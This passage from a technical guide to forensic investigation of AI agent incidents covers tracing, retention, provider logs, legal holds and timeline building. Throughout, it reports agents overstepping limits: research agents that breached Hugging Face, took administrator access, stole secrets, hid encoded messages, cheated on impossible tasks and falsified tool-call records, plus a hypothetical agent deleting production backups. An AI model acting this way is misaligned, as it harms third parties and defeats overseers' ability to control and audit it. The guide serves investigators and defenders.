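or one in 100,000. The probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^5, about 41%. The examiner will most likely have nothing, and otherwise will almost always have only part of the story. If the agents had shared one trace identifier, a single decision could have covered all of them, and the complete record would have survived one time in ten.

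A collector can wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, and can keep every trace that contains an error. This helps with crashes, but it can miss an email sent to the wrong person, because the mail server accepts the message and the trace records no error.

Sampling can also determine how long a platform keeps a trace. An older guide from LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, shows how to set a rule that keeps 10% of traces beyond 14 days. The rule applies to runs, LangSmith's term for spans, and one match preserves the whole trace, so the guide restricts the rule to the root run. Without that restriction, a trace of 20 runs would have an 88% chance of being kept (1 − 0.9^20). An examiner therefore needs the exact rule as well as the percentage to know what the surviving traces represent.

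### Spans lost under load or in a crash

*Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, the documentation for OpenTelemetry's C++ library, gives a default queue size of 2,048 spans and a default delay of five seconds between exports. When the queue is full, the library drops further spans. A sudden burst of activity can fill the queue, and that burst may be what an investigator wants to see.

If responders kill the agent, they lose the spans in the queue and usually those still in progress. The root span ends last, so a killed agent often leaves child spans whose parent is missing from the database. That pattern suggests a crash or a forced stop, although deleting the root span would leave the same pattern. A forced stop can protect local files from the harness's cleanup, but an orderly exit is better for traces because the program can send its remaining spans first.

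The collector also has a queue, and OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* gives its default size as 1,000 and says that operators must enable persistent storage to protect the data if the collector crashes. When the platform is unreachable, the collector retries for five minutes by default and then drops the oldest data, according to OpenTelemetry. After a 20-minute outage, the platform may therefore have nothing from roughly the first 15 minutes, even though the agents were working throughout.

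Some collectors count the spans they drop. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* advises operators to monitor this counter, where any value above zero means the collector is short of memory or its export queue is full. If the counter rose during the incident, the examiner can show that records are missing, though not which ones.

The platform may also reject data. LangChain sets hourly limits on LangSmith and rejects any runs beyond 25,000 in one trace. If each step of an agent produces two runs, one for the model and one for the tool, the trace is full after 12,500 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that takes about 69 hours, so the trace would have no record of an agent going wrong on the fourth day.

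### Redaction, editing and deletion

OpenTelemetry lets operators install code that changes messages before the library records them. This is a sensible way to keep passwords out of a database, but it means the platform never receives the original text. It can also prevent the simple matching that Yun and colleagues used on payments. If the code replaces every account number with the same row of asterisks, nobody can tell whether the bill and the payment named the same account. Replacing each number with its own consistent identifier would hide the number and still allow the comparison.

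*NovaFabric* surveys the official documentation of eleven tracing tools, including LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog, as it stood on 4 June 2026. None offered cryptographic proof that a secret had been removed from a stored record. None made stored traces tamper-evident, for example with a hash chain, so an administrator could alter one undetected. The survey supports the paper's case for its own system and did not test the products, but a vendor with either feature would probably have documented it.

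Users need no special skill to delete LangSmith traces. LangChain lets them do so through its API, either by trace ID, up to 1,000 at a time, or across a workspace by metadata such as a customer ID. Most deletions become final within six hours, and LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* confirms that its support staff cannot restore deleted traces. An employee who carries out a customer's privacy request in good faith could therefore destroy the trace of an incident involving that customer.

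Langfuse's *Data Retention* describes a nightly job that permanently deletes everything older than the project's current retention limit. If an administrator changes the limit to three days, the minimum, older traces can disappear that night. On LangSmith, a new retention period applies only to new traces.

The same difference affects preservation. On Langfuse, removing the retention limit before the nightly job runs protects existing traces. On LangSmith, neither lengthening the retention period nor adding a comment in the web interface extends retention for the incident's trace. Somebody has to export that trace or upgrade it, for example by submitting feedback through the API with the option to extend retention.

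### How long platforms keep traces

| Platform | Retention of agent traces |
|---|---|
| LangSmith, base | 14 days, as of March 2026 |
| LangSmith, extended | Up to 180 days for new traces since 14 September 2026; the standard period was previously 400 days |
| Langfuse Cloud | No automatic deletion unless the customer sets a limit; users can view 30 days, 90 days or 3 years of history, depending on the plan |
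| Langfuse, self-hosted | Indefinite by default |
| Datadog | 15 days by default; 30, 60 or 90 on some plans |

The Datadog figures come from Datadog's *Data Retention Periods*. If a client complains a month after the incident, a Datadog trace with default retention and a LangSmith trace with base retention will already be gone. On Langfuse Cloud's free plan, the trace will no longer be visible but may still exist, so the examiner should ask Langfuse before concluding that somebody deleted it.

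Parts of an expired trace can survive elsewhere. LangSmith may keep some metadata indefinitely. On LangSmith and Langfuse, developers can copy a trace's inputs and outputs into a dataset for testing, and the copy remains after the trace expires. A company that hosts Langfuse itself may have configured its file storage to keep old versions of files, which Langfuse's deletion commands don't remove.

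Records of a deletion can expire even sooner than the traces. Datadog keeps its audit logs for 90 days if the customer has enabled its Audit Trail product, and for seven days otherwise.

### Why a missing span does not show that nothing happened

A missing span can mean that the agent did nothing, or that the tool it used had no recording code. The span may also have been sampled out, dropped, refused, deleted or stored under another trace identifier. Spans aren't numbered in sequence, so a lost one leaves no visible gap.

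How much an absence proves depends on how likely the platform was to have the record. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not run a second time that morning, and finds no second trace. At 10% sampling, with no other losses, the probability that it ran falls only from 50% to 47%:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

Here 0.9 is the probability that sampling would have discarded the trace of a second run. If 99% of traces reached the platform and were still there, the absence of a second trace would reduce the probability of a second run to about 1%. An examiner who relies on a missing trace therefore needs the sampling rate, the drop counters and the retention settings for that day.

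A span missing from a surviving trace is usually stronger evidence that an action didn't happen than a missing trace is, because sampling normally keeps or discards whole traces. Other records in the trace can still contradict that inference. If a model's output contains a request to send an email and no tool span follows, the harness may have blocked the call, or it may have sent the email and lost the span. The mail provider's log can show whether the email was sent.

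### The case for using traces anyway

Despite these weaknesses, a trace is often the only surviving record that links a model call to its tool calls. The mail provider knows that an email went out, and the model provider may know what the model generated, but neither normally sees both. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a proposal for preserving records of agents that communicate with each other, likewise argues that investigations in general need the relationships between records as well as the records.

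Traces are also stored outside the agent's sandbox, so they can survive if the sandbox is deleted. If the agent's credentials let it add spans but not change or delete them, it cannot easily rewrite the spans it has already sent, though it may still be able to send false ones.

Recording traces routinely helps make them admissible in court. Under Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a business record can be exempt from the hearsay ban if the company made it at or near the time of the event, as a regular practice, and the other side does not show that it is untrustworthy. A company that traces every run is in a better position than one that switched tracing on after the first complaint. Heavy sampling or unexplained gaps give the other side grounds to challenge the traces.

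### Settings that raise the evidential value

An operator can address most of these weaknesses without new software:

- **Content:** Record the arguments and results of tools that send, pay or delete, and keep full messages in a separate store with tighter access. Put a digest of each stored message on its span.
- **Sampling:** Keep every trace from agents that have such tools.
- **Links:** Pass the trace identifier to subagents and other agents, and record the call identifier on both the model's side and the tool's.
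- **Loss:** Enable the collector's persistent storage, lengthen its retry period, and save the drop counters with the traces.
- **Versions:** Record the version of the agent, the conventions and the recording code.
- **Redaction:** Use consistent codes in place of asterisks, and log which rule removed what.
- **Control:** Give the agent credentials that can only add traces. Let few people delete traces or change retention, and keep the audit log longer than the traces.
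- **Retention:** Export traces on a schedule to write-once storage. Langfuse, for example, can export them automatically to a customer's own cloud storage.

The drawback of recording content is that the store will then hold customers' emails and account numbers. An operator who can't justify capturing everything should start by recording the arguments passed to tools that can do damage. In the client list case, that alone would have preserved the recipient's address.

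## Evidence held by model providers

A trace on an observability platform is a copy that the agent's own software sent. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has a separate record of the same model calls, and some evidence exists only there. An investigator usually has to request it from the company, often within 30 days.

### What only the provider has

The provider has each request as it reaches the model and each reply as the model generated it. The harness's record can differ because the server may change the request before the model runs. The provider's copy is also harder for an agent to tamper with than a local transcript, because the agent would normally have to break into the provider's systems.

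Providers also run safety classifiers, programs that score prompts and responses for signs of misuse. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can include these scores alongside the prompts and responses. A high score means the classifier flagged the exchange, possibly by mistake.

When customers see only a summary of a model's reasoning, only the provider could have kept the full text. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR after the Hugging Face attack contained the agents' full reasoning, and one agent had written, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A log of the agent's commands could not have shown that it had recognized this limit.

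Programs such as Codex store the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks. If the provider has deleted its own copy of the reasoning but still has the key, these blocks may be the last record of it. An investigator should save them and ask the provider to keep the key.

A transcript usually gives the model's name, but the name may not identify the exact version. OpenAI lists some models with a date in the name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and others without one, such as gpt-5.6-sol. If the name has no date, the investigator needs the provider to confirm which version was used on the day of the incident.

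The provider also controls the serving configuration, which is everything around the model that affects its output, including hidden instructions, default settings, filters, and the software and hardware that run it. Unless the model is open, only the provider has its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### How long an investigator has

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's documentation and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*. *Covered Models* lists the models that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. In November 2026 it listed the Mythos and Fable models from version 5 onwards.

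| Record | Standard retention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API: abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API: responses stored by default | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI API: conversations and agent state | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI API: background responses the customer chose not to store | About 10 minutes |
| Anthropic API: prompts and replies | Deleted within 30 days |
| Anthropic covered models: prompts and replies | At least 30 days |
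| Anthropic: content flagged as a policy violation | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: safety scores for flagged content | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic: data attached to customer feedback | 5 years |
| Anthropic business chats and coding sessions | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |

A record kept for "at least 30 days" should still exist throughout that period, but one kept for "up to 30 days" may be deleted sooner. Suppose the assistant that emailed the client list on 10 March used an ordinary model through Anthropic's API, and the client complains on 1 April. The provider must delete the exchange by 9 April and may already have done so. If the assistant used a covered model, the record should still exist on 8 April.

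These retention periods can run out before anyone detects an incident. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents were linked to the Hugging Face attack. The earliest related misuse that its technical report describes in detail took place 73 days earlier, on 8 May. OpenAI could check its own training and test records, but a customer with a similar delay and only 30 days of provider logs would have lost the logs from the first six weeks.

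Flagged content is kept longest, which helps if the classifier flagged the problem. A classifier probably would not flag an email sent to the wrong client, so the record of it would not be kept for the longer period. Even when content is flagged, the text can be deleted five years before the classifier's score. An investigator would then know that the classifier had flagged something but could not check what.

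Customers can also delete evidence themselves. According to OpenAI's documentation, conversation records last until someone deletes them, so an employee can remove them the day after an incident. For personal plans, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a 30-day limit for removing a deleted conversation from its back-end systems, so Anthropic may still be able to recover the conversation for a short and uncertain period.

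An investigator can also request data from the wrong company. When a customer uses a covered model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If the investigator asks Anthropic for that data, Anthropic could truthfully answer that it has no copy.

### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not keep their content. OpenAI's version, zero data retention, removes customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a response. Some parts of the API, including the one for saved conversations, can still store data, and OpenAI may keep an image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. For some customers, OpenAI can also, after notifying them in writing, withdraw zero retention from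 particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks.

An investigator should ask whether the contract specified zero retention and which features the agent used, because conversations the agent saved through the API may still exist.

Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. It explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, its staff cannot read the retained conversations, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. That log could help document the chain of custody by showing who opened the evidence before an outside investigator received it.

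Customers objected to the change, and Anthropic has since loosened the rule. As of November, it offers eligible customers zero retention with the Fable models for a limited time. It is also introducing a system in which customers keep the 30-day record themselves. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer holds the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans the stored data. If a scan finds a possible problem, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets an alert, but no access to the data.

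OpenAI has been testing a comparable system that would give it a limited signal about the type of misuse while keeping prompts and responses inaccessible to its staff, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*. The article also reports that Google offers zero retention for its Gemini models under specific conditions.

These arrangements address a reasonable concern about confidential data, but they also leave the evidence with the customer, who is sometimes the suspect. If a company's employee used an agent to commit fraud, the provider would have only an alert and a date, and the investigator would have to get the content from the company.

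### Preservation requests, legal holds and court orders

A preservation request is meant to stop the provider from deleting particular records while someone works out who is entitled to see them. It needs to be specific, because a provider can't search its records using a description like "the agent that emailed our client list". It should give the account and project, the model, the time range in UTC and any response identifiers from the transcript. It should also cover the classifier scores, the exact model version and the serving configuration, which a request for "chat logs" would miss.

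A private company's request does not usually bind the provider. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a contract with an AI vendor may not cover forensic cooperation, so this is best agreed before an incident. Law enforcement has more power. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government body can require providers of communication and remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. The Act dates from 1986, and it is debatable how its categories apply to a model API.

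A legal hold is a duty to suspend routine deletion of records that may matter to a legal dispute or investigation. In US federal litigation, this duty begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it covers data the party controls even if another company stores it. If the client whose details leaked threatens to sue, the assistant's owner should preserve any conversations saved in its provider account as well as the files on its own machines. The hold does not normally cover the provider's internal logs, because the provider is not a party to the dispute. A party usually needs a subpoena to get those logs, and they may have been deleted by then.

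A court order can override a provider's deletion schedule, but it can't recover what the provider has already deleted or never stored.

### The preservation order in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known order of this kind came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission, and they sought ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how often it reproduced those articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

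The order covered ChatGPT's free, individual paid and Team plans, as well as the API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements. If an agent ran on the ordinary API that June, OpenAI may therefore have kept a record of it long after the usual 30 days, although the order gave nobody outside the case a right to see it.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users uninvolved in the case. The publishers replied that people who used ChatGPT to bypass a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, so normal deletion could remove the relevant evidence. A ChatGPT user who tried to join the case compared the order to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected the comparison because an order to keep documents for a lawsuit does not make the court a surveillance agency.

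The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and the court approved the change on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, as well as new logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then argued about how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, but OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the matching conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Conversations that reproduced no articles were also relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

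District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. He found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting access gave users enough protection. He also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

The publishers' argument for the full sample applies to agent investigations too. If a provider hands over only the sessions in which an agent misbehaved, investigators can't work out how often it behaved properly under similar conditions. But an agent's logs can contain emails and documents from people who never dealt with the provider, so Judge Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is much weaker for them.

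### The EU e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 has let prosecutors and courts in most EU countries send a preservation or production order directly to a service provider's representative in another member state. The regulation applies to providers that offer services in the EU, even if they store the data elsewhere. A preservation order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. It continues for longer if the issuing authority confirms that it has requested production of the data.

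Whether an order can reach a model provider depends on the service. The regulation covers communications services. It also covers services that store or process data for their users, if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chat product with a saved history plausibly qualifies, as does an API for saved conversations. A model API that returns an answer and keeps only a temporary abuse log is a harder case, because the storage is incidental. The regulation does not mention language models, so courts will have to decide which model services it covers.

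The orders are also limited to criminal proceedings, so a company investigating its own agent can't issue one, though a suspect's lawyer can ask for one. They cover only subscriber, traffic and content data that the provider has when the order arrives. In the client list case, an order on 5 April might save the API record from 10 March, but one on 15 April would be too late. Model weights and serving configurations don't fit easily into any of the three categories, so an investigator who needs them would probably have to rely on national law or the provider's cooperation.

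### When a provider withdraws a model

A provider may retire a model before a dispute reaches court. The transcript survives, but the investigator can no longer rerun the model to test what might have caused its behaviour, and a newer model could react differently.

When a provider retires a model, customers lose access, but the provider may or may not keep the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later testing possible but does not give outside investigators a right to do it. An investigator should not assume that other providers keep their weights, or that a published retirement date is when the weights are deleted. The problem is smaller with open models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them.

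Providers can also discontinue related services. OpenAI shut down its video-generation API on 24 September 2026. Its documentation still lists the earlier retention periods, with the caveat that they do not guarantee access to the files after the shutdown.

Stored weights are also only part of the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews of OpenAI's public products. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was publicly available at the time, but an investigator who tested the public version would have been testing a different system. To recreate the original, the provider would need the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), prompt format, sampling settings, filters and serving software. The July agents had also read thousands of messages from each other, so a single agent in an empty environment might behave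 quite differently even with the same configuration.

### Access to the evidence in July 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI preserved the model that had done most of the damage, made it unavailable for testing, and stopped all training and inference with it on 25 July. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down all work using this family of research models and locked the weights, though it found and shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July. It also began changing the encryption keys of the checkpoints it had moved to restricted storage. Relying on the stored weights later will require a digest of the decrypted weights, because the digest of an encrypted file changes when the file is encrypted with a new key.

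OpenAI agreed on 29 July to the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigators could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual filters on hacking requests, but used it mainly to analyse the records.

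The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI had limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal package server, that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems that continued until 19 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

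The evidence arrived in stages, which METR describes in unusual detail:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | About 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of agents' activity on the main message board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages related to Hugging Face, they could trace only three. That is 20%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. Because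 the search would have missed some matches, OpenAI estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

On 3 August, the investigators had proposed a broader request for data. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial additional time, and the work went ahead with the existing set. After the coverage test, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time using a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and identified the probable agent behind another six. The 93 exact matches are compatible with coverage between about 86% and 97%.

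The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool-call records. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent and one of the main organisers. If the investigation had ended in early August as planned, its report would have missed both facts. An outside investigator should therefore always ask how the provider selected the records, and test the selection against another source.

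The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incidents, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, and the investigation did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

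OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the public report, except the broad terms of the engagement. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders.

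The lack of access to the model matters most for questions about causes. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks they couldn't solve as intended, and METR concluded that this contributed to their behaviour. The transcripts support that explanation, because the agents repeatedly referred to the impossibility of their tasks. But to measure how much this mattered, someone would have to give the same model both solvable and impossible tasks under otherwise equal conditions. OpenAI could still run this test in an isolated environment with outsiders present, as long as it has kept the right checkpoint and a record of how it ran the model in July.

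## Building a super-timeline from agent records

By this stage an examiner may have the agent's transcript, a disk image, traces from an observability platform and some records from the model provider. Each source has its own clock and gaps. To work out what happened, the examiner merges them into a super-timeline, a single chronological list of events from all the sources.

Older forensic timelines relied mostly on file system timestamps, such as when a file last changed. These rarely show why the file changed, and an intruder can alter them. Kristinn Guðjónsson's *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline* (2010) presented a program that also extracted timestamps from event logs, browser histories and other files, and combined them in one list. Its successor, Plaso, does this for many more file types. Plaso works on an agent's machine like any other, but the examiner may have to write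 a parser for the agent's transcript.

### From separate logs to one list

Suppose a coding agent with access to a company's cloud account deletes two production backups. The transcript shows what the model requested, the sandbox log shows which programs ran, and the cloud provider's audit log shows what happened to the backups. The examiner begins by listing every source, with the period it covers, the clock it uses and who could have altered it. The list should include sources that no longer exist, because their absence may explain gaps in the timeline.

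Next, the examiner converts each record into an event with standard fields: the original time, the actor, the action, any identifiers, and the record's position in its source file. The examiner should also add a field for what the time refers to. A harness may timestamp a message when the model starts to reply, when the reply is complete, or when it writes the line to disk. If the reply takes 40 seconds, the choice of timestamp shifts the event by up to 40 seconds.

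A single event can span many records. Most of the 1.2 million message-board entries that METR received were fragments of encoded files, and a single file could fill thousands of entries. After reassembly, METR had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Encoding can also hide the identifiers an examiner needs. In the Hugging Face case, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators identified after decoding, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

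After converting all times to UTC and correcting for clock errors, the examiner joins records that share a call, run or trace identifier. Some call identifiers are unique only within a session, so matching both the session and call identifiers is safer. A link counts as recorded if both records contain the same identifier, and as inferred if the examiner relies on similar times, the same account or matching content.

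An examiner should remove a record as a duplicate only if it is the same record collected twice, for example because an exporter resent a batch after a timeout. If the transcript, the sandbox log and the cloud log all show one deletion, the examiner should keep all three records and attach them to a single event, because they support each other. Removing every record with matching text would also erase real actions, because agents sometimes repeat a command. Elastic, a security software company, reports that Hugging Face's responders observed the agents retrying actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds.

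Gaps in the record need their own timeline entries, with a start, an end and, if known, a cause. METR found that when an agent's container reset, the transcript could lose its most recent part and the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but messages it had already posted stayed on the message board. A timeline of such a run may therefore contain a message with no record of the action behind it, and the agent may later repeat the work.

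Finally, the examiner records separate grades for how certain each time and each link is, because they can be sure that a backup was deleted at 10:00 but unsure who deleted it.

### Correcting a clock

Suppose the agent sends a request to the cloud service at 10:00:00.2 and gets the answer at 10:00:00.9, both by the agent's clock. The service logs the request at 10:00:03.5 by its own clock. It must have handled the request after the agent sent it and before the answer arrived. If it did so immediately after the agent sent the request, the service's clock is 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3 seconds ahead of the agent's. If it did so just before the answer arrived, its clock is 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6 seconds ahead. The examiner therefore knows only that the service's clock is between 2.6 and 3.3 seconds ahead.

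A faster call narrows the range. If the agent sends another request at 10:04:10.0 and gets the answer at 10:04:10.3, and the server logs it at 10:04:13.1, the server's clock is 2.8 to 3.1 seconds ahead. The narrower range applies to both calls if the difference between the clocks has not changed in those four minutes.

If two ranges don't overlap, something is wrong. Suppose a call an hour later puts the server 4.0 to 4.2 seconds ahead. The difference between the clocks has grown by at least 0.9 seconds, but a clock that runs 50 parts per million fast gains only 0.18 seconds an hour. Either software has reset one of the clocks or the examiner has matched the wrong records.

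Imprecise logs widen the range. If the server cuts its times to whole seconds, "10:00:03" could mean any moment up to 10:00:04, and the first call shows only that the server is 2.1 to 3.8 seconds ahead. The method also assumes that the server logs a request before answering it. If the server may log it later, there is no lower limit, and even with uncut times the call shows only that the server is at most 3.3 seconds ahead. Any correction could be wrong, so the examiner should keep the original time beside the corrected one.

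### Why causal order outranks timestamps

A call always comes before its result, so if a recorded identifier links the two and the timestamps put the result first, the timestamps are wrong. Leslie Lamport set out the general rule in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). One event comes before another if the same process did them in that order, if the first is sending a message and the second is receiving it, or if a chain of such steps connects them.

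An agent's loop provides many of these steps, since each result enters the context before the model makes its next request. An examiner can order these events without a clock if the identifiers are intact.

Some tools return as soon as a job starts, so a "job accepted" result can correctly come before the deletion it refers to. Lamport's order shows only that an earlier event could have influenced a later one, not that it did.

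Records from agents that work in parallel give only a partial order of events, meaning that the sequence of some pairs is unknown. If two agents each take two steps and never communicate, there are six possible orders for the four steps. With ten steps each, there are 184,756. A message between the agents can rule out many of these orders. If one agent posts a message after its last step and the other reads it before taking its first step, only one order remains.

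An examiner can use corrected times to order other pairs of events, but only if their time ranges don't overlap. If one agent deleted a file between 10:00:07.7 and 10:00:08.0 and another read a copy between 10:00:07.9 and 10:00:08.3, the examiner should report the order as unknown. Timeline software sorts all events into a single column, so it shows an order even for these pairs. Giving each agent its own column, with arrows for the messages between agents, avoids this problem.

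### Ten events from three logs

The timeline of the deleted backups might look like this. The harness and the sandbox run on one machine and share a clock. The examiner has subtracted 2.8 to 3.1 seconds from the cloud provider's times.

| No. | Source | Original time | Corrected time | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcript | 09:59:52.0 | 09:59:52.0 | The user asks the agent to delete old test backups | Start of the session |
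| 2 | Transcript | 10:00:00.1 | 10:00:00.1 | The model requests call c1, to list the backups | Recorded: parent identifier |
| 3 | Sandbox | 10:00:00.2 | 10:00:00.2 | Program 311 starts and contacts the cloud service | Recorded: c1 |
| 4 | Cloud | 10:00:03.5 | 10:00:00.4 to 00.7 | The service lists 12 backups under request r1 | Recorded: r1 is in the result of c1 |
| 5 | Transcript | 10:00:00.9 | 10:00:00.9 | The harness saves the result of c1 | Recorded: c1 |
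| 6 | Transcript | 10:00:07.0 | 10:00:07.0 | The model requests call c2, to run a cleanup script | Recorded: parent identifier |
| 7 | Sandbox | 10:00:07.1 | 10:00:07.1 | Program 312 starts | Recorded: c2 |
| 8 | Cloud | 10:00:10.8 | 10:00:07.7 to 08.0 | The service deletes the March production backup | Inferred: the agent's credential, during the script |
| 9 | Transcript | 10:00:09.0 | 10:00:09.0 | The harness saves the result of c2, "cleanup complete" | Recorded: c2 |
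| 10 | Cloud | 10:00:14.0 | 10:00:10.9 to 11.2 | The service deletes the April production backup | Inferred, weakly: the agent's credential |

Without the clock correction, the March backup would appear to have been deleted almost two seconds after the script finished. The agent's developer could then argue that someone else deleted it. The corrected time puts the deletion during the script's run, which makes the script the most likely cause.

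The April deletion comes after the script's result even with the correction. The script may have left a job running in the background, or another person or program may have used the same credential. The examiner should look for programs that program 312 started and compare the network addresses behind the two deletions.

The examiner corrected the clock using calls with a recorded link. If the examiner had instead assumed that program 312 deleted the March backup and used that deletion to set the clock, it would be circular to use the corrected time as evidence against program 312.

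### Hugging Face's 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July 2026 attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is the largest public example of this kind of work. It was published on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's accompanying animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

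The reconstruction combines some of the agents' logs with Hugging Face's own. The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox outside both companies and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from that sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Its investigators mapped the logged actions to shell commands and test submissions, then matched these with Hugging Face's logs, including those from its API and the machines that process datasets. They also deciphered most of the encrypted material with the help of an open-weight language model.

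noze lists the number of actions on each day:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The daily figures add up to exactly 17,613, which matches the replay. OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. So at least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, came before that, and Hugging Face's own logs would probably have shown few of them.

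That early part also has the weakest support, because the agents had full control of the outside sandbox and could have edited its logs. Hugging Face's own records provide a check on the actions that reached the company, but the best check on the earlier ones would be the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI holds.

### OpenAI's table of events

OpenAI's technical report ends with a table of 69 entries, dated from 07:59 UTC on 20 April to 00:55 on 20 July. Many entries describe an event as the "first confirmed" or "first known" of its kind. Each of these dates is the latest that the first such event could have happened, because another log may contain an earlier example.

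In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from a talk that OpenAI gave in early August. It begins with the start of a training run on 7 May. The next day, an agent discovers that it can write files to Artifactory, the internal package server. OpenAI's later table dates the first known file that agents wrote there to 20 April, 18 days before that discovery. An examiner should therefore write that the activity began "no later than" 20 April.

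The two companies also seem to disagree about when events in the outside sandbox happened. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows commands running there with full administrator rights from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI describes a customer's application on the cloud service Modal that appears to be the same sandbox. OpenAI's table lists the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34.

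The simplest explanation is that OpenAI is missing an early record. OpenAI's table shows that agents shared a key to the sandbox at 03:32, so they could have been running commands by 04:01. But one company may have converted its times wrongly, or the two accounts may describe different sandboxes. A wrong time zone would shift every event by the same amount, so an examiner with both sets of records could test for one by comparing the times of several commands that appear in both.

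### Estimating times that nobody recorded

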